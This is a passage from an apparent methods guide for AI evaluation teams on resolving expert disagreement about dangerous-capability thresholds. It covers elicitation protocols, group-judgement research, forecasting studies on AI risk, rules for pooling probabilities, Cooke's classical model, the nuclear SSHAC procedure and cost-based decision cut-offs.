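| Maple | 20 | 40 | 30 | 80% | 20 to 40 |
| Slate | 10 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 8 to 28 |

The panel sees a graph of these ranges, labelled with code names, and the group's average. The facilitator might start with Maple and Slate, because each one's range excludes the other's best guess. Heron's and Maple's best guesses are the furthest apart, but Heron's range includes Maple's 30. The adjustment is only a rough aid to comparison, and anyone who thinks it misrepresents their view can correct it in the second round.

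The facilitator picks contrasting answers and asks what could make the true number that high or that low. Maple might have assumed that novices could ask the model for help whenever they got stuck, while Slate assumed they would have a single conversation with it beforehand. In the version by Murray and colleagues, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, also probe the experts' reasons. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and nobody has to agree with the others or change their first answer. The analyst combines the second estimates by a fixed rule and sends the result to the panel for a final check. The written record shows both the combined estimate and each person's second estimate.

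Hemming and colleagues illustrate the benefit of discussion with a panel that estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the experts gave a best guess of 0.50 or lower, but the other expert's guess was so high that the average was 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true value of 0.14. Using the median instead would have limited the outlier's influence, but the team would not have learned whether that expert had made a mistake or knew something the others didn't. Hemming and colleagues therefore advise against removing unusual estimates before the panel has discussed them.

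*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports that combined judgements almost always beat individual ones, and that the process removed ambiguity and further improved the estimates. Some of the procedure's developers also ran the study, so independent tests would be more convincing. The researchers could also check the answers to their questions, which an evaluation team usually can't do.

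### Delphi, IDEA or an open meeting

In a classic Delphi study, participants communicate only through a facilitator's written summaries. In an open meeting, people say what they think from the start. IDEA combines Delphi's private estimates with the direct discussion of an open meeting.

| | Classic Delphi | IDEA | Open meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Often weeks or months | In the Cybench workshop, 15 minutes per task. For a full panel, two to six weeks after two weeks to four months of preparation | An hour or two |
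| Cost | Low per person, so it suits large panels | Needs a facilitator, an analyst and a lot of the experts' time | Low |
| Who knows each person's view | Only the organisers | Only the organisers see names on the estimates, but people reveal opinions when they talk | Everyone |
| Handling of dangerous details | Evidence and reasons circulate in writing | A workshop can keep them in the room, but a remote panel can't | They can stay in the room |

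For a disputed rating, IDEA's main advantage over Delphi is that people can question each other. Maple and Slate could exchange written summaries for weeks without noticing that they were picturing different novices. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that adding a single discussion to a Delphi process improves accuracy. Delphi is better when the panel is too large or too scattered to meet, or when junior staff would be afraid to contradict a senior colleague even with a good facilitator.

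The strongest argument against IDEA is the time it takes. Murray and colleagues report that one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts with a rare combination of skills. A developer with several AI models to assess can't do that for every result. As a quicker compromise, everyone can write down the four answers before an ordinary meeting and again afterwards. This takes a few minutes per question and preserves the most important part of the procedure. The team can then save the full version for questions on which the first estimates fall on both sides of a threshold.

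Code names protect people less in a small team. If five evaluators have worked together for years, they can probably guess who gave the highest estimate, and they will know once that person defends it. But the second estimate is still private, so someone can change their mind without conceding in public, or keep an unpopular view without defending it again.

### Evidence that only one person has

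Groups tend to talk about what everyone already knows. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member read all the information, 83% of groups chose the candidate the researchers had designed to be best. In other groups, the researchers divided that candidate's good points among the members, so each person saw only a few. These groups still had all the information between them, but fewer than a quarter chose the best candidate.

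*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of this kind, with 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more of the information that everyone had than of the information that only one person had, by two standard deviations. They were eight times less likely to find the best answer when each member had only part of the information than when everyone had all of it. Groups that mentioned more of their members' unique information made better decisions. Meeting online or in person made no difference.

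The researchers arranged the information so that the facts everyone knew pointed to the wrong answer. In an evaluation team, the unshared evidence will sometimes support the conclusion the team would have reached anyway, so the eightfold difference overstates the usual harm. The danger is greatest when everyone has read the same summary and a few people have looked further. One evaluator may have found copied answers in the transcripts, and another may know from experience that novices usually fail at a step the test leaves out. If the team spends an hour on the headline score, both points may go unmentioned.

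A facilitator can check whether the group discusses information that only one member has by asking each person beforehand what they have read or seen that the others probably haven't, then ticking off each item as the group discusses it. Any items left unticked at the end are a clear sign that the discussion has failed, even if everyone agrees.

### Agreement without accuracy

People also move towards each other's estimates without learning anything new. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Switzerland factual questions about geography and crime. The students worked in sessions of 12, answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Depending on the question, they saw either no one else's answers between attempts, the group's average or every individual answer. When students saw other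 people's answers, their own answers became more alike and they grew more confident, but the group's average didn't become reliably more accurate.

Suppose three evaluators estimate a probability at 10%, 20% and 60%, and the true figure is 50%. Their average is 30%. If they all move towards the average and finish at 28%, 30% and 32%, the average is still 20 points too low. The new estimates also seem to rule out 50%, which was within the original range, so the original estimates would have been more informative to whoever chooses the risk level.

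Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) challenged the idea that influence always has this effect. For *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, they recruited 1,360 people online, in groups of 40, for tasks such as estimating the calories in a meal. Some participants answered alone, while others could revise their answers after seeing the average answer of the people they were connected to. The group's average became more accurate in networks where everyone had the same number of connections. When one person was connected to everybody, the result depended heavily on whether that person was right, and errors were more likely to grow.

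The equal networks improved because people with more accurate answers tended to change them less. If the evaluator who said 60% moves only to 55%, while the other two move to 30% and 32%, the average rises from 30% to 39%. This makes the average more accurate only if the evaluator who moves least is also the better informed. The shape of the network can't fully explain why the two experiments differ, since everyone in the Swiss sessions also had equal influence. A team therefore can't assume that equal influence will make its average more accurate, but it has good reason to avoid having everyone wait for one senior person's opinion. That person should speak last or, better, only answer questions until the second estimates are in.

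Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, suggest two ways to get more from disagreement. One is to control who hears which views, as Becker and colleagues did. The other is to have people exchange the reasons for their judgements as well as the judgements. An evaluation team can do both by dividing a large panel into smaller groups that discuss separately and then exchange reasons. The two Cybench groups settled on different views but never got to exchange reasons with each other.

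It also helps if everyone who changes an estimate writes a sentence explaining why. "I hadn't realised the model could see photographs of the experiment" is new evidence. "Most people were higher than me" may be a sensible reason to move under conciliation, but the team will already count other people's views when it combines the estimates. If many people give the second kind of reason, the team should use the first estimates to judge how far apart its members are.

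### Real dissent and appointed dissent

Teams often guard against easy agreement by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured view regardless of their own opinion. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared groups in which one member sincerely held the minority view with groups in which a member was assigned to argue for it. They tested three versions of the assigned role, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. Sincere dissent led the other members to come up with more and better solutions than any version of the role did.

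Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) studied 135 groups of three people in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. Each group had to choose one of four job candidates, and could identify the best one only by combining information that different members held. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever succeeded. Groups whose members disagreed at the start did better, even when none of them preferred the best candidate. They did better still when one of them did. Groups with a single dissenter benefited as much as groups whose three members all wanted different candidates. The researchers traced most of the benefit to more intense discussion, and some of it to a more balanced use of the information.

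So a dissenter can improve a team's judgement without being right, because the others have to look harder at what they know. An assigned devil's advocate is easier to ignore, since everyone expects the objections and nobody has to change the advocate's mind. Both experiments measured how well groups solved problems or chose between options, so they don't show that dissent makes probability estimates more accurate. But they do give a facilitator good reason to look for real disagreement in the private first estimates before assigning someone to argue against the group. If everyone gave nearly the same number, the team could invite someone who reached a different conclusion about an earlier model. If no such person is available, a devil's advocate is still worth trying, but the team shouldn't treat the advocate's failure to persuade anyone as evidence that the favoured view is right.

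### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

If people still disagree widely after a facilitated discussion, they can try an adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which opponents work out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. Saeri and colleagues recommend it for the disagreements their Delphi study left unresolved. The closest test of how well it works on AI risk comes from the Forecasting Research Institute.

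The institute had already tried ordinary persuasion in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters discussed their forecasts for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI.

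The Forecasting Research Institute ran the follow-up for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and announced the results in March 2024. It recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The 11 concerned participants were all subject experts, found through staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism community. Both groups read background material, wrote forecasts and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

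According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the estimates changed as follows:

| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 167 times at the end. Many participants didn't attribute even these changes to arguments they heard during the project.

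The institute found moderate evidence that misunderstanding didn't cause the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out the first point in the concerned group's own summary, which was that survival requires many things to go right. This omission is significant because someone who thinks catastrophe requires a long chain of events will start from a much lower probability of catastrophe than someone who thinks safety requires one.

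The participants learned a lot about where they disagreed. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform humans at most economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They gave fairly similar chances, 30% and 40%, of some severely bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years. They differed most over speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

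The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would mostly be known by 2030. The project's published data, Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, includes each person's forecasts conditional on each question's answer. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if one did, and the concerned group would worry less if none did. Yet the institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair. Most of the other leading cruxes mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group cared most about research on making AI safe, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and real examples of AI seeking power.

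Researchers in other fields report more changes of belief. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of participants in adversarial collaborations, in which about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Participants in those projects often ran new studies together, which participants in the AI project couldn't do for a question about 2100.

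*Why They Disagree* (2025) proposes a less laborious way to find cruxes, using software to extract the main arguments from podcast interviews with prominent AI optimists and pessimists. Its analysis suggests, as the institute's project did, that people disagree mainly about causes and predictions rather than morals. An evaluation team could do something similar with its members' written reasons before deciding whether a long discussion is worthwhile. But public arguments may leave out reasons people don't think to mention, and the method isn't designed to bring the two sides together.

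### What the institute has found since

The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated progress on four measures of AI. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and subject experts 24.6%. Accuracy on these short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with views about long-term risks, so the results don't help much in deciding whose estimate for 2100 to trust.

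The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from a separate project, a regular panel survey about the future of AI. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that runs up to 10, a change comparable to the rise of humans. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, without an organised debate. The survey can't show why people changed their answers, and it measured the size of AI's impact rather than its danger. But the result fits the sceptics' statement that events would persuade them rather than arguments.

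An evaluation team has a better chance of reconciling its judgements than the 22 participants did. The institute chose them because they disagreed strongly, and asked them about an outcome decades away. Evaluators usually disagree about a particular model and can often test part of the dispute within weeks.

### When to stop talking and run a test

A facilitator can tell that a discussion is finished when people repeat their reasons without adding new ones. A running list of reasons on a shared screen makes this easy to see. If the second estimates are also close to the first, and everyone has shared the evidence that only they had, another round is unlikely to help. If nobody checks for unshared evidence, the estimates may be stable only because the group never discussed what would have changed them.

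Sometimes the group can stop earlier, because it has found a crux that only a new measurement can settle. Murray and colleagues suggest choosing what to measure by finding the disagreement or uncertainty that most affects the total risk. In the earlier malware example, evaluators A and B differed mainly over whether criminals could turn a model's solutions to separate technical problems into malware that works on a real network. A put the chance of this at 0.5 and B at 0.1.

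To test that part alone, the team could recruit 20 groups with the skills of a typical criminal group and give them the solutions, a fixed time limit and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Each group would try to make the malware work on a realistic practice network, isolated from the internet. Before the trial, A and B would agree on the network's defences, what counts as success, who does the scoring, and a cut-off of six successes. If A's figure of 0.5 is right, at least six groups will succeed about 98% of the time. If B's 0.1 is right, that will happen only about 1% of the time. (If the safeguards depended on uplift rather than on the total chance of success, the team would also need groups without the model.)

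A and B should then write down how each result would change their overall estimates. These figures are invented:

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 36% | 6.3% |
| Chance that six or more groups succeed | 70% | 10% |
| Estimate if six or more succeed | 45% | 27% |
| Estimate if five or fewer succeed | 15% | 4% |

A gives six or more successes only a 70% chance because A isn't certain that 0.5 is right. Each person's answers should also be consistent with their current estimate. For A, 0.7 × 45% + 0.3 × 15% = 36%, and for B, 0.1 × 27% + 0.9 × 4% = 6.3%. If the sum differed from the current estimate, the evaluator would need to revise one of the figures.

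If the team requires stronger safeguards at a 20% chance of success, this trial is very useful, because six or more successes would put both evaluators above 20% and five or fewer would put both below it, although they would still disagree about the exact figure. Another set of hacking puzzles would be far less useful. If good results would move A only to 38% and poor results only to 34%, and B would barely move either way, the team would spend money and still have the same disagreement.

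Writing the answers down in advance also makes it harder for either evaluator to dismiss an unwelcome result as unrealistic. If A would stay above 20% even if no group succeeded, the team should ask what result would bring A below 20%. A may reasonably ask for a longer time limit or more skilled participants, and the team can change the trial before paying for it. If no result would change A's position, the trial can't settle the dispute.

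## Combining estimates that remain apart

Suppose five evaluators have agreed on the wording of a capability threshold, shared their evidence and discussed it. They still put the chance that a model has crossed the threshold at 2%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 40%. A trial would take months, and the company has to rate the model this week. The team can report one combined figure, the five separate estimates, or both.

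A combined figure is easier to act on than several conflicting ones. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) opens with a governor who must decide whether to evacuate Miami when different forecasting models put the chance of a hurricane at 10%, 25% and 70%. But a single figure hides disagreement. The five evaluators' mean is 12%, as it would be if they had all said 12%, even though the panel includes someone who thinks the AI model may well be dangerous and whose reasons might justify a delay.

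Reporting only the spread can mislead too. Readers may take "2% to 40%" as a range that probably contains the truth, when it only shows how far apart the evaluators' best guesses are. If the evaluators share an error, the truth could easily lie outside the range. One careless answer can set the top of the range, and adding people can widen it but never narrow it, so a larger panel can look less certain even when its average is more accurate. Reporting only the spread also lets a manager who wants to release the model quote just the 2%.

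The team should report a combined figure along with each individual estimate and the reasons behind that estimate. It should choose the rule for combining the estimates before anyone sees them, because the usual rules give very different answers.

### Three rules, three answers

The mean is (2 + 3 + 5 + 10 + 40)/5 = 12%. The median is the middle estimate, 5%. The third common rule uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

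| Estimate | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds | 0.0204 | 0.0309 | 0.0526 | 0.1111 | 0.6667 |

Multiplying the five odds together gives 0.00000246. The fifth root of that, 0.0756, is the geometric mean of the odds, which converts to a probability of 0.0756/1.0756, or 7.0%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that taking the geometric mean of the odds is the same as averaging their logarithms, or log-odds.

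The rules differ mainly in how they treat extreme estimates:

| Panel | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five | 5% | 7.0% | 12% |
| Without the 40% evaluator | 4% | 4.2% | 5% |
| 40% changes to 80% | 5% | 9.8% | 20% |
| 2% changes to 0.01% | 5% | 2.5% | 11.6% |

The median would be 5% whether the highest estimate was 11% or 99%. That is useful if the outlier probably misread the question and nobody can check. But a good discussion should already have corrected such mistakes, as it did with the starfish estimates, so someone who still says 40% afterwards probably has a reason.

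*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when each rule gives the correct probability. Averaging is correct when one of several interpretations applies and nobody knows which. For example, four evaluators might trust the test results and estimate the risk at 5%, while the fifth thinks the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability and estimates it at 40%. If each evaluator has a one-in-five chance of having the right interpretation, the probability is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%. The fifth evaluator's estimate contributes eight of those twelve percentage points. If the team thinks the fifth evaluator's interpretation has only a 10% chance of being right, it should use that weight instead, which gives 8.5%.

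The geometric mean of odds is correct when all the evaluators base their estimates on the same evidence. It also makes sense if they interpret the evidence in the same way and differ only by random errors in converting it to a number, provided those errors are about the same size on the log-odds scale. On that scale, a rise from 2% to about 4% counts as much as a rise from 40% to 57%, because both double the odds. This makes the rule sensitive to differences between small probabilities, but it also lets one very confident sceptic pull the result down. An estimate of exactly 0% makes the result 0%, whatever the others think.

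If the evaluators still disagree about what the tests show, the mean of their estimates is the best default. It gives weight to the outlier's interpretation, which may be correct, and it keeps one person's near-certainty that the model is safe from overwhelming everyone else's estimates.

### When the outlier knows something

All three rules can give badly wrong results if the fifth evaluator has evidence that the others lack. Suppose this person also started at 5%, then saw confidential laboratory results and moved to 40%. This raised their odds from 0.0526 to 0.6667, or by a factor of 12.7. If the others can't see the results but trust the fifth evaluator's interpretation, they can multiply their own odds by the same factor. The other four estimates then become 21%, 28%, 40% and 58%, and the panel's mean rises from 12% to 37%.

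*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* uses the example of a monster under one of three beds to show how averaging can lose information. One expert checks the first bed, another checks the second, and neither finds anything. Together they have almost proved that the monster is under the third bed, but averaging their probabilities gives that bed only 49.98%. In an evaluation, the three beds could be three explanations for a high score: leaked answers, a lenient grader or real ability. If one evaluator rules out leaks and another rules out the grader, together they should be much more confident that the ability is real than either is alone.

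Tammet and colleagues give the rule for combining two people's separate evidence. If o₁ and o₂ are their odds, and both started from the same probability π, then:

combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π

The last term prevents the starting probability from counting twice. If two people started at 50% and moved to 70% because of different evidence, their combined odds are 7/3 × 7/3 = 5.4, a probability of 84%. If they moved because of the same evidence, the answer is still 70%. The formula requires each person's probability to be well calibrated. It also requires the two pieces of evidence to be independent of each other, both when the model has crossed the threshold and when it hasn't.

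### Extremising

Extremising is a compromise between averaging and treating all the evidence as separate. The analyst averages the log-odds and multiplies the result by a number greater than 1, which pushes the combined probability away from 50%. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies in which this improved scores in forecasting tournaments. Participants in a tournament may each know something different, so their average can be too cautious.

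A factor of 2 lowers the five evaluators' combined estimate from 7.0% to 0.6%. This happens because the calculation starts from 50%, so even the 40% estimate counts as evidence that the model is safe. But if similar models had crossed such thresholds about 5% of the time, the 40% estimate would be strong evidence of danger. The table shows the effect of different starting points. A factor of 5 is equivalent to assuming that the five evaluators have completely separate evidence.

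| Starting probability | No extremising | Factor of 2 | Factor of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0% | 0.6% | 0.0002% |
| 10% | 7.0% | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 7.0% | 9.8% | 24% |

A team that can't justify a starting probability shouldn't extremise, since the choice of starting probability can determine whether the result is alarming or reassuring. It also shouldn't extremise if the evaluators have all read the same test results, because that would count the same evidence several times. The case for extremising is also weaker after a thorough discussion, which is meant to share information that only one evaluator had.

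Even people with separate evidence may overstate it. Tammet and colleagues show that if two people with independent evidence each exaggerate their log-odds by a factor of k, the right multiplier for their average log-odds is 2/k. If k is 3, the multiplier is two thirds, which moves the combined estimate towards 50%.

### Combining ranges and multi-step estimates

Evaluators who give ranges also need a rule for combining those ranges. Averaging the lower limits and averaging the upper limits can produce a range in which every number seems implausible to every evaluator. For example, if one evaluator expects 5 to 15 of 100 novices to succeed and another expects 60 to 80, the averaged range is 32.5 to 47.5.

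*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports a test of this kind of averaging on 33 expert panels. In 18 of them, the combined ranges fitted the true answers poorly enough to be rejected as inaccurate at the 5% level.

A better method is a mixture, in which a computer repeatedly picks one evaluator at random and draws a value from that person's distribution. The result keeps both plausible ranges, 5 to 15 and 60 to 80, and the gap between them.

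The same method helps when a risk has several steps. Suppose one evaluator gives two steps a 90% chance each, for an overall chance of 81%, and another gives them 10% each, for an overall chance of 1%. The average of the overall chances is 41%. If the team averages each step first, it gets 50% × 50% = 25%, which is wrong if one of the two evaluators is right about both steps. Murray and colleagues avoid this in their risk models by picking one expert at random for each simulation, with an equal chance for each expert, and using all of that expert's figures.

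*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) proposes a similar mixture for estimates of how well security measures work, and illustrates it with eight experts. But its initial version then uses only a single cautious figure, so the final calculation leaves out the disagreement that the mixture preserved. The paper also gives more weight to people who rate their own expertise highly, which is hard to justify given that status was a poor predictor of accuracy among Burgman's experts.

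### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model sets the weights by testing the experts on questions from their own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or will learn them later. The experts give ranges for both the test questions and the questions being assessed, and the analyst calculates two scores.

The calibration score shows how well the expert's ranges match the true answers. It is the probability of results at least as bad as the expert's if the stated ranges were accurate. Someone who gives ten 90% ranges should miss about one answer. If the ranges were accurate, three or more misses would happen 7% of the time, and seven or more about once in 110,000. (The full version also uses the expert's middle estimates, so it can detect answers that are consistently too high or too low.)

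The information score rewards narrow ranges. It compares the expert's distribution with a flat one covering all plausible values. In a simple case, the expert spreads 90% of the probability evenly over a fraction f of the scale and the other 10% evenly over the rest. The score is then:

0.9 × ln(0.9/f) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/(1 − f))

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. The table uses the simplified calibration score for three invented experts who answered ten questions on a scale from 0 to 100.

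| Width of 90% range | Misses | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 points | 1 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 65% |
| 20 points | 3 | 0.07 | 1.15 | 35% |
| 5 points | 7 | 0.000009 | 2.38 | About 0% |

The third expert's very narrow ranges can't make up for missing seven answers. The analyst can also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to anyone below it, choosing the minimum that gives the combined panel the best score.

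Weights like these could change the five evaluators' mean considerably. If the evaluator who estimated 40% did best and received a weight of 0.4, with 0.15 for each of the others, the weighted mean would be 19%. If that evaluator did badly and received 0.04, with 0.24 for each of the others, it would be 6.4%.

### Whether performance weights work

*Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, by Colson and Cooke, examines 33 studies that organisations commissioned between 2006 and March 2015. Each panel had 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 test questions. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, so testing seems to be necessary.

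Colson and Cooke found that performance weights did better than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when both were scored on the questions used to set the weights. That comparison favours performance weights, because the analyst has already seen who did well on those questions. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights using 80% of the questions and scored both methods on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least that strong would be about 0.001.

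Performance weights won on a score that multiplies calibration by information. They gave about twice as much information as equal weights, but their calibration score was only about 75% as high. Their narrower ranges are valuable in much engineering work, but a team worried about a rare catastrophe could reasonably prefer the wider, better-calibrated ranges from equal weights.

Earlier evidence was also weaker. Clemen, who first questioned whether the weights would work on new questions, left out one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies. Chance alone would produce a result that good about 21% of the time, and the 14 studies weren't a random sample. Eggstaff and colleagues later found that the performance-weighted panel's median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions. But those predictions came from repeatedly dividing the questions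 in a few dozen studies, so they amount to far fewer independent tests.

Cooke invented the method and co-wrote the most favourable review here, but the 26 wins are good evidence. A bigger limitation is that cross-validation only shows that performance on some test questions predicts performance on others. Researchers rarely learn the answers to the questions that panels met to discuss, so they usually can't check whether the weights improved those estimates.

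### Finding test questions for AI risk

Performance weights depend on true outcomes. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) points out that these may not be available when a team has to combine opinions. For AI risk, the worst outcomes haven't happened. When smaller incidents do happen, people may dispute whether the attacker would have succeeded without AI.

The most practical substitute is to have evaluators forecast test results, as suggested earlier, and give a range for each. A company that tests models regularly could collect ten results fairly quickly. The questions should cover several models and different kinds of test, because an evaluator who underestimates one model may miss all ten of its scores for the same reason, and the calibration score would include these as ten separate errors.

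The forecasts used to weight evaluators' judgements should concern the same part of the argument as those judgements. Someone who follows benchmarks closely may predict scores well without knowing whether a novice could grow a virus. The team could use benchmark forecasts to weight judgements about the model's ability, and forecasts of uplift trials to weight judgements about what people would do with it. Neither kind of forecast would show much about how well an evaluator judges the risk of catastrophe.

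Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions of how much AI models will help participants in cybersecurity uplift studies. They think this may be the least noisy evidence they can get for checking their risk models. They also suggest looking for changes in real attacks. One of their risk models predicts a large rise in ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI can solve nearly all the tasks in BountyBench, a hacking benchmark. If the attacks didn't rise, that would count against the risk model. A rise would be harder to interpret, because AI models and criminals' methods change at the same time.

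They have also tried a test that doesn't require waiting for an outcome. They gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, having secretly falsified three and the reasons for them. The expert argued that all three were wrong. An evaluation team could run the same test with evidence it understands well, but it should also count how many correct estimates each person rejects, since someone who objected to everything would catch every false one.

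Until a team has a reasonable record from such tests, equal weights are safer, as the earlier calculation with error variances showed.

### The procedure for earthquake hazard

Earthquake specialists have a similar problem when they assess nuclear plants. Large earthquakes are rare, so different models of ground shaking can fit the limited data. In the 1980s, two major studies of nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States produced significantly different results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and an industry research institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). According to the NRC, disagreement among experts had led to disagreement about how much shaking a plant's design should allow for.

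The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) published a procedure in 1997 that doesn't require experts to agree on one model. The procedure's goal, according to NRC's 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, is to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is the distribution's upper and lower limits.

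There are four levels of study. A Level 3 study, one of the two most demanding, goes roughly as follows:

1. A technical team collects the relevant data and models, and holds a workshop to find out what is missing.
2. At a second workshop, specialists argue for particular models while the team questions them.
3. The team builds a set of models, gives each a weight and records its reasons, including its reasons for leaving any model out.
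4. At a third workshop, the team defends its draft to an independent review panel that has followed the project from the start.
5. The team revises the models and completes the report. The panel then writes a letter stating whether the team followed the procedure and justified its decisions.

The team assigns weights to interpretations rather than to people. If four of the five evaluators interpret the test results in the same way, their interpretation counts once, with a mean of 5%. The fifth evaluator would argue for the 40% interpretation, and the team would leave it out if it depends on a misreading. If it is defensible, the team might give it a weight of 10%, which makes the combined figure 8.5%, or a weight of 50%, which makes it 22.5%.

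The NRC tells teams to leave out an indefensible view rather than give it a small weight just to seem inclusive, because including it can distort the results. Simple averaging, by contrast, includes every view, whether or not its holder can defend it.

### What an AI evaluation team can borrow

Separating the role of arguing for one interpretation from the role of weighing all of them would work well for a disputed risk level. In SSHAC studies, a team member can openly switch to arguing for their own model and then return to an impartial role. The NRC reports that people who did this were willing to reveal their models' weaknesses and sometimes proposed dropping the models.

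Evaluators could also copy a precaution the NRC suggests against working towards a convenient answer. Early results are shown only relative to a reference case, so the team can't see whether the predicted shaking exceeds what a planned design can withstand. Similarly, an AI company's analyst could show evaluators which assumptions matter most without revealing whether the current total would require stronger safeguards.

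A full study would be too slow for most AI models. A Level 3 study takes at least half of a project manager's working time. One of its benefits is that the assessment should last for a reasonable period, but a new AI model can make an assessment obsolete within months. The NRC's approach to updates is more useful. It starts with a small Level 1 study to check whether new information requires a larger revision. A developer could study one kind of harm in detail, then do a smaller check for each new model.

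Earthquake models can also draw on recorded earthquakes and the physics of the ground, while there are few data on attacks with AI, and attackers can change their plans when safeguards change. The NRC considers its procedure suitable for other natural hazards, such as tsunamis, but said in 2018 that there was too little experience to write detailed guidance for them. The procedure also cannot settle what counts as "meaningful" help under a threshold.

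The hardest part to transfer is deciding which views are defensible. The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can show whether a team has captured the right range, so confidence in the result depends on the process and the review panel. An AI company has fewer qualified reviewers, and they may share the team's assumptions. Four evaluators who are confident in the test results could too easily dismiss the 40% view as indefensible. To prevent this, the company could require the team to publish its reason for excluding a view, along with a reply from the person who holds it.

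## Choosing a risk level when the team is still divided

A team that has agreed on a combined probability still has to turn it into a risk level. To do that, the company must decide how likely a danger has to be to justify stronger safeguards. It must also decide who chooses the final level, because some evaluators may still object to the choice.

### How likely is likely enough

Suppose p is the probability that a model has crossed a capability threshold. The company can make two mistakes. It can pay for safeguards the model doesn't need, at a cost of F, or it can miss a real danger, at a cost of M. If it treats the threshold as crossed, it wastes F with probability 1 − p. If it doesn't, it loses M with probability p. It should therefore treat the threshold as crossed when:

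p × M > (1 − p) × F

Adding p × F to both sides and dividing by F + M gives the cut-off:

p > F / (F + M)

If M is nine times F, the cut-off is 10%. If M is 99 times F, it is 1%.

Estimating M is the hard part. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose the safeguards cost $1 billion, an attack would do $200 billion of damage, and a dangerous model released without safeguards has a 5% chance of leading to one. The expected damage is $10 billion. A company that misses the danger saves the $1 billion, so M is $9 billion and the cut-off is 10%. If the chance of an attack is 1%, M falls to $1 billion and the cut-off rises to 50%. If the chance is 5% but the safeguards would stop only half of the attacks, M is $4 billion and the cut-off is 20%. Two evaluators who agree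 on p can therefore want different risk levels because they disagree about how likely an attack is or how well the safeguards work.

The company pays for the safeguards, while outsiders would suffer most of the harm. A manager who gave the $9 billion in harm only a tenth of its proper weight would raise the cut-off from 10% to 53%. The company should therefore set the ratio of M to F before the test results arrive, and ideally publish it.

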